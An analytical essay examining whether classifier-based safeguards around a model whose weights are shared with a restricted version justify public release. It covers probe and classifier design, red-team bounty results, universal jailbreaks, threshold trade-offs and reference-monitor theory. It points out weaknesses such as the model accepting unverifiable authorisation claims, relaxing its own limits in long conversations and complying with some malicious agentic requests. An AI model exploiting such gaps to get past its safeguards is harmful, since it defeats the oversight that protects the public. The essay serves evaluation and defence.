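# Can safeguards around an unchanged AI model justify releasing it more widely?

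## One model released in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released one large language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, describes the two as configurations of one model with the same underlying weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They differ in their filters. When Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifts some of those filters for Mythos users, depending on the work it has vetted them for.

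In April, Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to Glasswing's members. It said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. The public version came less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards had improved, and it now judged them "robust enough for a general release". The decision therefore relies on filters around a model that Anthropic thinks could cause serious damage if the public had it without them.

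Anthropic has repeated the arrangement twice. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for that pair states that their weights are identical. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". The only interruption came on 12 June, when a US export-control directive led to the suspension of the first pair, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored both models.

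### Weights, refusals and filters

To generate text, a language model converts the words it receives into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. The weights are the fixed numbers used in those multiplications. Training sets them, and once training ends, they determine what the model can do. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

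The control a developer can have over a model depends on who holds the file. Fable is a hosted model, so users reach it only through servers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's own platform, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Every request and answer passes through servers that the customer does not control, so the company can inspect and block either. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Its developer can publish filters alongside it but cannot make anyone use them, or stop people from fine-tuning the model, which means training it further to change its weights and therefore its behaviour.

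Two things can stop a hosted model from helping with a harmful request. One is training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining such requests. The refusals it learns are part of its weights. Anthropic measured these refusals in the 5.1 model by switching off its production filters and sending single harmful requests in seven languages, on 16 subjects that included illegal drugs and targeted violence. According to the September card, 94.67% of the answers were harmless. Adding the instructions that Anthropic places at the start of every conversation on its consumer site raised the figure to 99.53%. The graders were deliberately strict and failed some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

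However, trained refusals cannot explain the difference between a public and a restricted version, because both versions have them. In the same table, the June pair scored almost the same without the site's instructions, with Fable 5 giving harmless answers 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%. The gap is smaller than the margin of error, as expected when one model is measured twice.

The difference comes from the safeguard layer, which is everything a developer places around a model at the time of use to stop misuse, without changing the weights. At Anthropic, its main parts are classifiers, separate AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Unlike a trained refusal, a classifier lets the developer switch it on for one customer and off for another while giving both the same weights. Anthropic planned more variations than the two product names suggest. At the June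 launch, it described a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters from Fable 5 but keep the cybersecurity filters.

People who want a forbidden answer look for ways around both kinds of protection. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets an answer the safeguards were meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of such answers. Attackers can reuse it, so it is far more valuable to them than a jailbreak that works on only one question. Developers hire people to look for jailbreaks before attackers find them. Testing safeguards by trying to defeat them with permission is called red teaming.

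### Comparable releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also offers restricted cybersecurity versions of its models, but it has generally trained them further. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a fine-tuned variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses less, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. The site Claw Times describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as a variant trained to be more permissive. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) calls a more permissive version of the public GPT-5.6 Sol. That description could equally mean extra training or lighter filtering.

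OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest model in the series, which appeared on 5 November, as "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" while staying within the limits a researcher sets. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) says it is built on GPT-6 Astra, the company's general model. OpenAI's wording suggests that Astra was trained further, which would make the new model's weights different from Astra's.

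OpenAI has come closest to Anthropic's arrangement with a middle tier of access. Claw Times reports that this tier, between the ordinary GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, let verified defenders use GPT-5.5 itself with more precise safeguards. OpenAI thus appears to have offered the same weights with two filter settings, though less was at stake because it kept its most permissive behaviour for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was trained separately.

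OpenAI relies on safeguards to justify releasing a dangerous model widely. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, announced the broad release of Astra, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own risk policy. OpenAI says that a suitably equipped Astra can find previously unknown flaws and devise attacks that exploit them, even against many systems with strong defences, without a human directing every stage. The company said it had significantly strengthened its protections in response. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, and that the safety work was meant to restrain the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users.

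The evidence for Google is weaker. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash among the models whose most cyber-capable configurations are restricted to a separate access tier. A "configuration" could be the same weights with fewer filters or a different model.

The distinction affects what an attacker can gain. If a company has trained the restricted version further, the public version may lack some of that version's skill. An attacker who defeats the public filters then gets only what the public weights contain, whereas one who defeats all of Fable's filters gets Mythos. This makes Anthropic's pairs the clearest test of whether safeguards alone can justify a release.

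### What the filters hold back

Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, built a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to do something its user has no right to do. The model received 50 categories of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147. Starting from each category, it had to take over Firefox's JavaScript engine and copy a secret to another directory. Anthropic ran five trials per category with the safeguards off. In the September card, it reports that Mythos 5.1 produced full working exploits in 245 of the 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release.

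Opus 5 got at least as far as controlling a processor register, halfway on the test's scale, in 87.2% of trials, and Mythos 5 did so in 90.0%. Mythos was only slightly better at beginning an attack but much better at finishing one, which is the part an unskilled attacker would most want a model to do.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack on someone's browser. Mozilla had already patched the flaws in Firefox 148, and the test left out the sandbox that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, along with other defences. The model also started from flaws that someone else had found. In a harder test in the same card, Mythos 5.1 was given roughly 830 entry points into fully patched open-source programs and had to find a flaw unaided before exploiting it. It reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for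 Opus 5. The 98% success rate in the Firefox test is therefore good evidence of skill at one stage of an attack, but much weaker evidence of how often a whole attack would succeed.

Fable 5.1 has no score of its own on these tests. Its classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so in practice Opus 4.8 did the work, and the company concluded that Fable offers no uplift on such tasks over that older model. Uplift means how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools, so a claim of "no uplift" depends on which tools the model is compared with. Anthropic compared Fable with another of its own models, and the conclusion applies to Fable with its filters working.

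### The argument for wider release

Anthropic puts the case for releasing Fable in half a sentence. The model has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, it wrote when announcing the November pair, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Six things have to be true for that step to be sound:

1. *Access*: the public can reach the weights only through the safeguard layer.
2. *Coverage*: the layer recognises the requests that matter.
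3. *Robustness*: determined attackers cannot cheaply get past it.
4. *Increment*: what leaks through adds little to what other tools offer.
5. *Response*: the developer finds and repairs breaches before they do great harm.
6. *Balance*: the benefits exceed the remaining risk and the cost to users.

Anthropic's classifiers run on its own servers, so they would not restrict someone running a stolen copy of the weights. In the June card, Anthropic conceded that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It added that it did not believe such states were prioritising this. A theft like that would do the same damage if Fable had never gone on sale, so the risk counts against building and storing the model as much as against releasing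 it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more closely tied to wide release. Anthropic says it worries that a competitor could copy much of Fable's ability this way and then publish the copy without safeguards.

A failure of coverage would require no skill from the attacker. If nobody had designed a filter for a certain kind of harmful request, a person could make it in plain words, and only the model's trained refusals could prevent it from answering. At launch the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and the development of rival frontier models. The boundaries within each area are also matters of judgement and can change. Since September, Anthropic has let everyone use Fable to search for vulnerabilities in source code, on the view that this mostly helps defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs,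 where requests are more likely to come from attackers. If that judgement is wrong, a classifier that applies it perfectly will still let through requests that should be blocked.

Anthropic wrote in June that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The premise is therefore about how much time and money an attack takes, and a single successful jailbreak does not refute it. A cheap, reusable jailbreak that spread would refute it, because anyone who had it could use Fable as if it were Mythos. Vetting Mythos users would then no longer keep out people who knew of the jailbreak.

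Because Anthropic expects some attacks to succeed, it also needs the increment and response premises. The harm from bypasses depends roughly on how many succeed, how much each adds to what the attacker could have done anyway, and how long the vulnerability stays open. A strong result on one of these can make up for a weak result on another. A filter that misses some attacks is tolerable if the answers that get through contain only what a search engine or a freely downloadable model would supply. If the increment premise fails, and those answers carry the full ability of the underlying model, even rare bypasses become serious. Whether the increment premise holds can also change without any change to Fable, because the tools Fable is compared with keep improving.

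The response premise depends on monitoring. In June Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic has since loosened the rule for Fable 5.2. The default is still 30 days, but eligible customers can use the model with no retention until Anthropic can offer them automated monitoring of data stored on their own infrastructure. If monitoring misses a technique, or fixing it takes months, the technique keeps working and more people learn it. Speed also matters more in some fields than in others. Closing an account can interrupt a hacking campaign that needs the model at every step, but it can't take back a piece of biological design that the user has already copied.

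Balance concerns whether the benefits of wide release outweigh the harms, while the other premises concern what the layer can do. The benefits come from the uses that wide release makes possible, mostly in software and research that the filters never touch. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions. The harms are the misuse that remains and the obstruction of legitimate work, which in June included most requests to do with biology or chemistry. Anthropic is judging this balance for a product it sells. If its judgment is wrong, releasing Fable was a mistake even if every filter worked as designed, because the company could have kept offering the model only to vetted users.

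## How the safeguard layer decides what to block

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5.1 to turn a known flaw in a web server into a working exploit. The model starts processing the request as usual, producing long lists of numbers, called activations, before it generates a word. A simple detector called a probe uses these activations, rather than the text, to determine whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the probe screens all of Fable's traffic and passes anything it flags to a classifier, which is also a language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. If it does, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

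A flag from the probe sends an exchange to the classifier but doesn't block it. A false alarm from the probe uses a little extra computing and goes unnoticed by the user, so Anthropic can set the probe to flag generously and leave the finer distinctions to the classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested an earlier system of this kind, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it in the background on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Fable's filters cover more subjects and block more freely, so neither percentage describes Fable.

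### Inside the probe and the classifier

The probe is little more than a weighted sum. For each token, the fragment of text that a model handles in one step, it multiplies every activation *a* by a learned coefficient *c*, then adds the products and a constant *b*:

z = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + b

A positive score *z* means that the exchange is more likely harmful than not, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the score into a probability. The sum takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion, some 20,000 times as many.

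Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but in use the probe must score every token before the answer is complete. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them explains how to make a toxin. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to e^z, so that errors count most where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The harmless opening then has little effect on training, while a high score in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one high score doesn't stop an answer.

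When the probe's score exceeds a set level, the classifier also produces a score. In the Sonnet 4.5 system, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, a probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −3 give a total of −0.25, so the classifier's low score narrowly outweighs the probe's high one. The classifier first checks the request, then checks the request and answer together as the model writes, so the system can cut off an answer partway.

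Combining the probe's score with the classifier's helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information, the probe and a classifier ranked the attempts less similarly than two classifiers did, and the probe and classifier together let the fewest attacks through. Anthropic also says in its plain-language summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. Recorded attacks are weak evidence for that claim because the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new detector. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, which is a reason not to let it decide alone.

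Fable 5.1's cybersecurity probe seems to flag a wider range of exchanges than the one on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes it as flagging anything related to cybersecurity, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 probe scored exchanges for harm. If the Fable probe does flag that broadly, almost all security work on Fable reaches the classifier, which has to distinguish defenders from attackers.

### Training from written rules

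Real conversations about making nerve agents are scarce, so Anthropic has language models write most of the training examples. The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025). It starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out permitted and forbidden content. The paper's chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

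A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers to them. The researchers produce more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use automated red teaming, in which they give a model descriptions of known attack techniques and have it devise new ones. To reduce false positives, they add harmless conversations written by contractors. The main advantage of the method is that the developer can respond quickly to a new threat by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining.

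Anthropic started building Fable's cybersecurity classifiers from a collection of harmful exchanges rather than from rules alone. It altered these exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, then added attacks from its automated red teamers over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible. The older weapons classifiers, by contrast, had mostly handled questions in a chat window.

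### The 2025 and 2026 tests

Anthropic ran and paid for the main tests of this method. The first was a two-month bounty programme on HackerOne, where companies pay security researchers to find flaws. Participants tried to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants and estimated their effort at 4,720 hours, with a lower bound of 3,242. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

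The researchers then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more rules about permitted content and new thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. When they applied the same improvements to the broader set of weapons rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

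These results come from two different systems. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, and none found a universal jailbreak. The practical version, which produced only 0.38% more refusals, had faced only automated attacks.

In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

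The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week. But a commercial product has far more than 339 users and is available for longer than a week.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to how Anthropic had defined success in the earlier bounty programme, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection. Of the jailbreaks described in the 113 reports, nine got substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions, and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest one.

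Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. If someone needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that partial answers are useless, and the researchers call their model of the process illustrative. The argument is reasonable for a long laboratory process but weaker for cybersecurity, where a single working exploit can be enough.

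Further testing at Anthropic exposed a weakness in the 2025 design. One classifier checked requests and another checked answers, so the system could miss an answer that looked harmless without its question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that checks both together. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and later replaced the cheaper one with the probe. Red teamers tested each version by trying to get answers to eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

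| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

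The final system clearly saves money, as Anthropic estimates it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the 2025 design's rate, the red teamers' 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and they found one in an estimated 1,736 hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort, so bounty hunters' results are a poor guide to what the most capable attackers can do.

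Jailbreaks that get past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's summary says the final refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the first generation's 0.38% in 2025. A fairer comparison is with the researchers' rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which the table shows refused 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that version, the new system reduced refusals by about a third.

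The 44% refusal rate, the 23.7% computing cost and the 95% block rate come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a design that Anthropic has since replaced. The 0.05% refusal rate is more recent, but it comes from a filter for weapons questions on a less capable model. Fable uses the same two-stage design, but Anthropic set it to block much more.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and its developer chooses the threshold, the score above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold increases recall, the share of harmful requests that the system catches. It also produces more false positives, which are requests that the system blocks by mistake.

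Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 99 of the 100 harmful requests in a million, along with 9,999 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for blocking to catch the last harmful request could block thousands more harmless ones.

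In both classifier papers, the researchers set a limit on false positives first, then accepted whatever recall they could get within it. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without raising refusals by more than 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it prioritized recall instead. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

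The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores a little too low, and it limits what a weak jailbreak can gain. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score slightly may unlock only material in the margin, which Anthropic would have been willing to release anyway. The margin does not stop a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look entirely innocent, because such a request scores below any threshold that leaves the product usable.

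Moving the threshold trades missed attacks against false positives, but a better classifier can reduce both. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate when they were larger or had more training data. Anthropic has combined both kinds of adjustment in Fable. In June it retrained the cybersecurity classifier to stop one reported bypass, and the new version flagged harmless coding requests more often. By September it had reduced false positives below the level at Fable 5's launch, but it kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more readily than those on the less capable Claude Opus 5.

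### Four tiers of cybersecurity request

Anthropic's rules define what counts as harmful, and the threshold determines how cautiously the system applies them. After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published its cybersecurity rules, which sort requests into four tiers.

| Tier | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a penetration test, in which a client pays for an attack on its own systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
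| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that a public server offers | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

Some prohibited techniques have defensive uses. For example, security teams practise evading antivirus software to improve it. Anthropic prohibits such techniques because they help attackers much more than defenders. The cybersecurity classifiers do not cover cheating in games, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets or fraud that involves no hacking. Other classifiers cover some of these areas, and Anthropic does not consider all of them harmful.

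The request for a web-server exploit at the start of this section belongs to the high-risk tier. A criminal and a hired tester could send it in identical words. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is asking and with what authority, and a classifier cannot establish either from the text. Better training won't solve this, so the company has to check identities some other way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can now apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

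One of the July rules must have been especially hard to apply. Anthropic wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and to allow searches for easier ones. Nobody can tell from a request how hard an undiscovered flaw will be to find, and the set of flaws that other models can find changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The September rule instead separates source code from compiled programs, which the classifier can detect in the request, but this distinction is a cruder measure of danger.

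Anthropic's coverage test offers some evidence that the classifiers follow the rules. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on its own examples from the prohibited and high-risk tiers. That score shows that the classifiers have learned the categories, but not how they handle disguised requests or kinds of harm that the examples leave out.

### The biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that harmful work in this field often resembles ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company used a crude one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos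 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of questions that triggered it "sometimes comically" broad.

On 7 August Anthropic replaced its biology classifier with a retrained version, after rewriting the constitution with advice from experts to describe harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's own tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more support in clinical work. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biological research. Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

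The biology filter is stricter than the cybersecurity filter about work with both good and bad uses. Anthropic would like to allow many requests in the low-risk tier of its cybersecurity rules, but in biology it blocks dual-use research as a class and directs professionals to its verification programme. This fits the fact that a leak in biology is harder to undo. The model that answers blocked requests also differed. In August, blocked biology questions went to Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the Opus 4.8 that answers blocked cybersecurity requests. The protection in each field therefore depends partly on how capable the substitute model is.

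### What the model refuses by itself

The safeguard layer would matter less if the model underneath reliably refused harmful requests. When Anthropic tested single harmful requests with the filters off and no added instructions, about 3.1% of Fable 5's answers failed, compared with 5.3% of Fable 5.1's.

This increase adds less to the burden on the cybersecurity and biology filters than it might seem to. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, which failed about 3.7% of the time, and traced most of the difference to questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Those subjects are mostly outside the filters that separate Fable from Mythos. The instructions on Anthropic's consumer site prevent most such failures, but businesses that use the model through Anthropic's API do not get those instructions and have to write their own.

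Anthropic's tests of the model as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks, are more relevant to hacking. In one test, Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, such as writing malware or code for flooding websites with traffic. It ran each request ten times, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. In another, the model refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, such as surveillance and the distribution of harmful content. Mythos 5 had almost the same scores, 90.7% and 85.71%. Without the safeguard layer, a person who asked outright for something malicious would therefore have roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting past the model's refusals, and could ask again.

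Jailbreaks succeed much more often against trained refusals than against classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red teamers' prompts in 2025, about 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier on requests cut the figure to 2%, and adding a second on answers cut it to 0.5%. Fable 5.1 is a much later model and may resist jailbreaks better, but Anthropic found that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Reviewers also saw it relax limits it had already set in long conversations. Both are serious weaknesses for high-risk requests, where the right response depends on whether the user is telling the truth.

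Anthropic could train the model to refuse more, but Fable and Mythos share their weights, so vetted security researchers would get the same refusals as the public. Anthropic therefore relies on the safeguard layer to block dangerous requests. Its policy confirms this, because it would have no reason to restrict Mythos if it trusted the model's refusals to stop serious hacking and weapons research.

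The refusals still add some protection, though less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If the model complied with 10% of malicious requests, the layer missed 1%, and the two failed independently, only one request in a thousand would get past both. Their failures probably aren't independent, because a convincing story about an authorised test could mislead both the model and the classifier, and the probe takes its readings from the misled model.

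## The reference monitor as a standard for the layer

Computer security already has a standard for components that decide who may do what. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and paid for a study of how to do this safely. The main concern was that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write programs to reach files above their clearance. The resulting *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a defence called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

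An attacker on Fable is in much the same position, with a valid account and the freedom to send any text. If the safeguard layer met Anderson's standard, Anthropic could defend wide release by pointing to the layer's design. Otherwise it has to rely on how attacks have gone so far. The standard has three requirements:

1. *Always invoked*: the monitor checks every access. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same requirements.
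2. *Tamperproof*: no user can alter the monitor.
3. *Verifiable*: the monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program that needed to read or write a file had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off. The supervisor did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to check completely. Testers had also broken into the system several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system of the time was open to similar criticism.

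### A permission check and a filter check

Suppose Ada tries to open her employer's payroll file. She has logged in with a password, so the operating system has a record of who she is. It looks up Ada's row and the payroll file's column in a table of permissions, finds that she has no right to read the file, and refuses access. The system doesn't use her reasons for wanting the file. An auditor can check the table entry by entry and needs to check the short lookup routine only once.

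Ada then asks Fable to write a program that encrypts every file in a folder. Secure backup software does this, and so does ransomware. Anthropic prohibits ransomware, so the layer has to infer which of the two she wants from the conversation alone, and Ada wrote her side of it. If she rewords her request, the scores from the probe and the classifier change, even though she wants the same program.

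The operating system relies on Ada's login and a table that someone else controls, neither of which she can change by typing. Fable's layer relies on text that an attacker may have composed to influence the result. If the operating system opens the file when the table denies her access, it has a bug, and a programmer can find the faulty line. There may be no faulty line to find when the classifier passes a request for ransomware. Anthropic can add examples and retrain it, but retraining can change other decisions too, as it did in June, when the corrected classifier began to flag harmless coding more often.

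Even a perfect classifier would need an exact statement of what to block, such as a permission table. Anthropic's rules are written in ordinary language, so two careful readers could disagree about whether they cover a borderline request.

### Anderson's requirements applied to Fable

Fable comes closest to meeting the requirement that the monitor check every access, because the probe screens all of its traffic. The classifier, however, sees only what the probe passes to it. The share of harmful requests that the system blocks is therefore:

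share blocked = share the probe flags × share of flagged requests that the system then blocks

If the probe flagged 99% of harmful requests and the system blocked 98% of those, it would block about 97% overall. Improving the classifier could not raise the total above 99%, because the probe, the simplest part of the layer, is the only part that is always invoked, in Anderson's terms.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this requirement complete mediation and add that it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Anthropic can tie a request to an account, but an account does not show what its owner is authorised to attack.

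The layer also resists tampering fairly well. Customers cannot edit the probe or the classifier, so an attacker who gets a request past Fable's classifier has not changed it for anyone else. But users still choose the classifier's input, and if it wrongly allows a request, the effect for that request is the same as switching the classifier off.

The layer fails on verification, because no one can check it well enough to rule out such wrong decisions. The probe is a short weighted sum, but its inputs come from the whole of a very large model, so no one can tell from its coefficients which requests it will miss. The classifier is itself a language model. The 300,000 instructions in GCOS III were too many to check in 1972, and a network with billions of weights is far worse. Size is only part of the problem, since a reader could look up the effect of each GCOS III instruction, while a single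 weight in a neural network has no such defined meaning by itself.

Anthropic therefore relies on testing. Red teaming existed in 1972 as "tiger teams", and Anderson considered it weak proof of security. The results depended heavily on who was in the team, and fixing the flaws it found gave no assurance that it had found them all. Every tiger team that Anderson knew of had broken in, but if one failed, the only possible conclusion would be that "the security state of the system is unknown".

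That judgement is too strict for Fable if it means that failed attacks provide no evidence. Thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak show that one is not easy for those testers to find, but they cannot show that none exists, which is what Anderson wanted to certify. Anthropic does not claim that none exists either, and in its September card describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1 as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

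### Permission, simplicity and privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They say that when a design breaks one, its builders should check whether the resulting problem matters. Complete mediation and four others apply directly to Fable.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Fable's layer instead allows every request that it finds no reason to block, so a request involving a kind of harm that nobody anticipated reaches the model. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that mistakes are also easier to notice in a system that refuses by default, because users complain when they are wrongly refused, while access that is wrongly allowed may go unnoticed. Fable's users have good reason to report harmless requests that the layer blocks, but attackers have no reason to report harmful ones that it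 misses, so complaints will tend to push Anthropic towards looser filters.

Anthropic came closest to a fail-safe default with Fable's original biology filter, which it has since narrowed. A general assistant could hardly apply the principle everywhere, because nobody can list every harmless request in advance.

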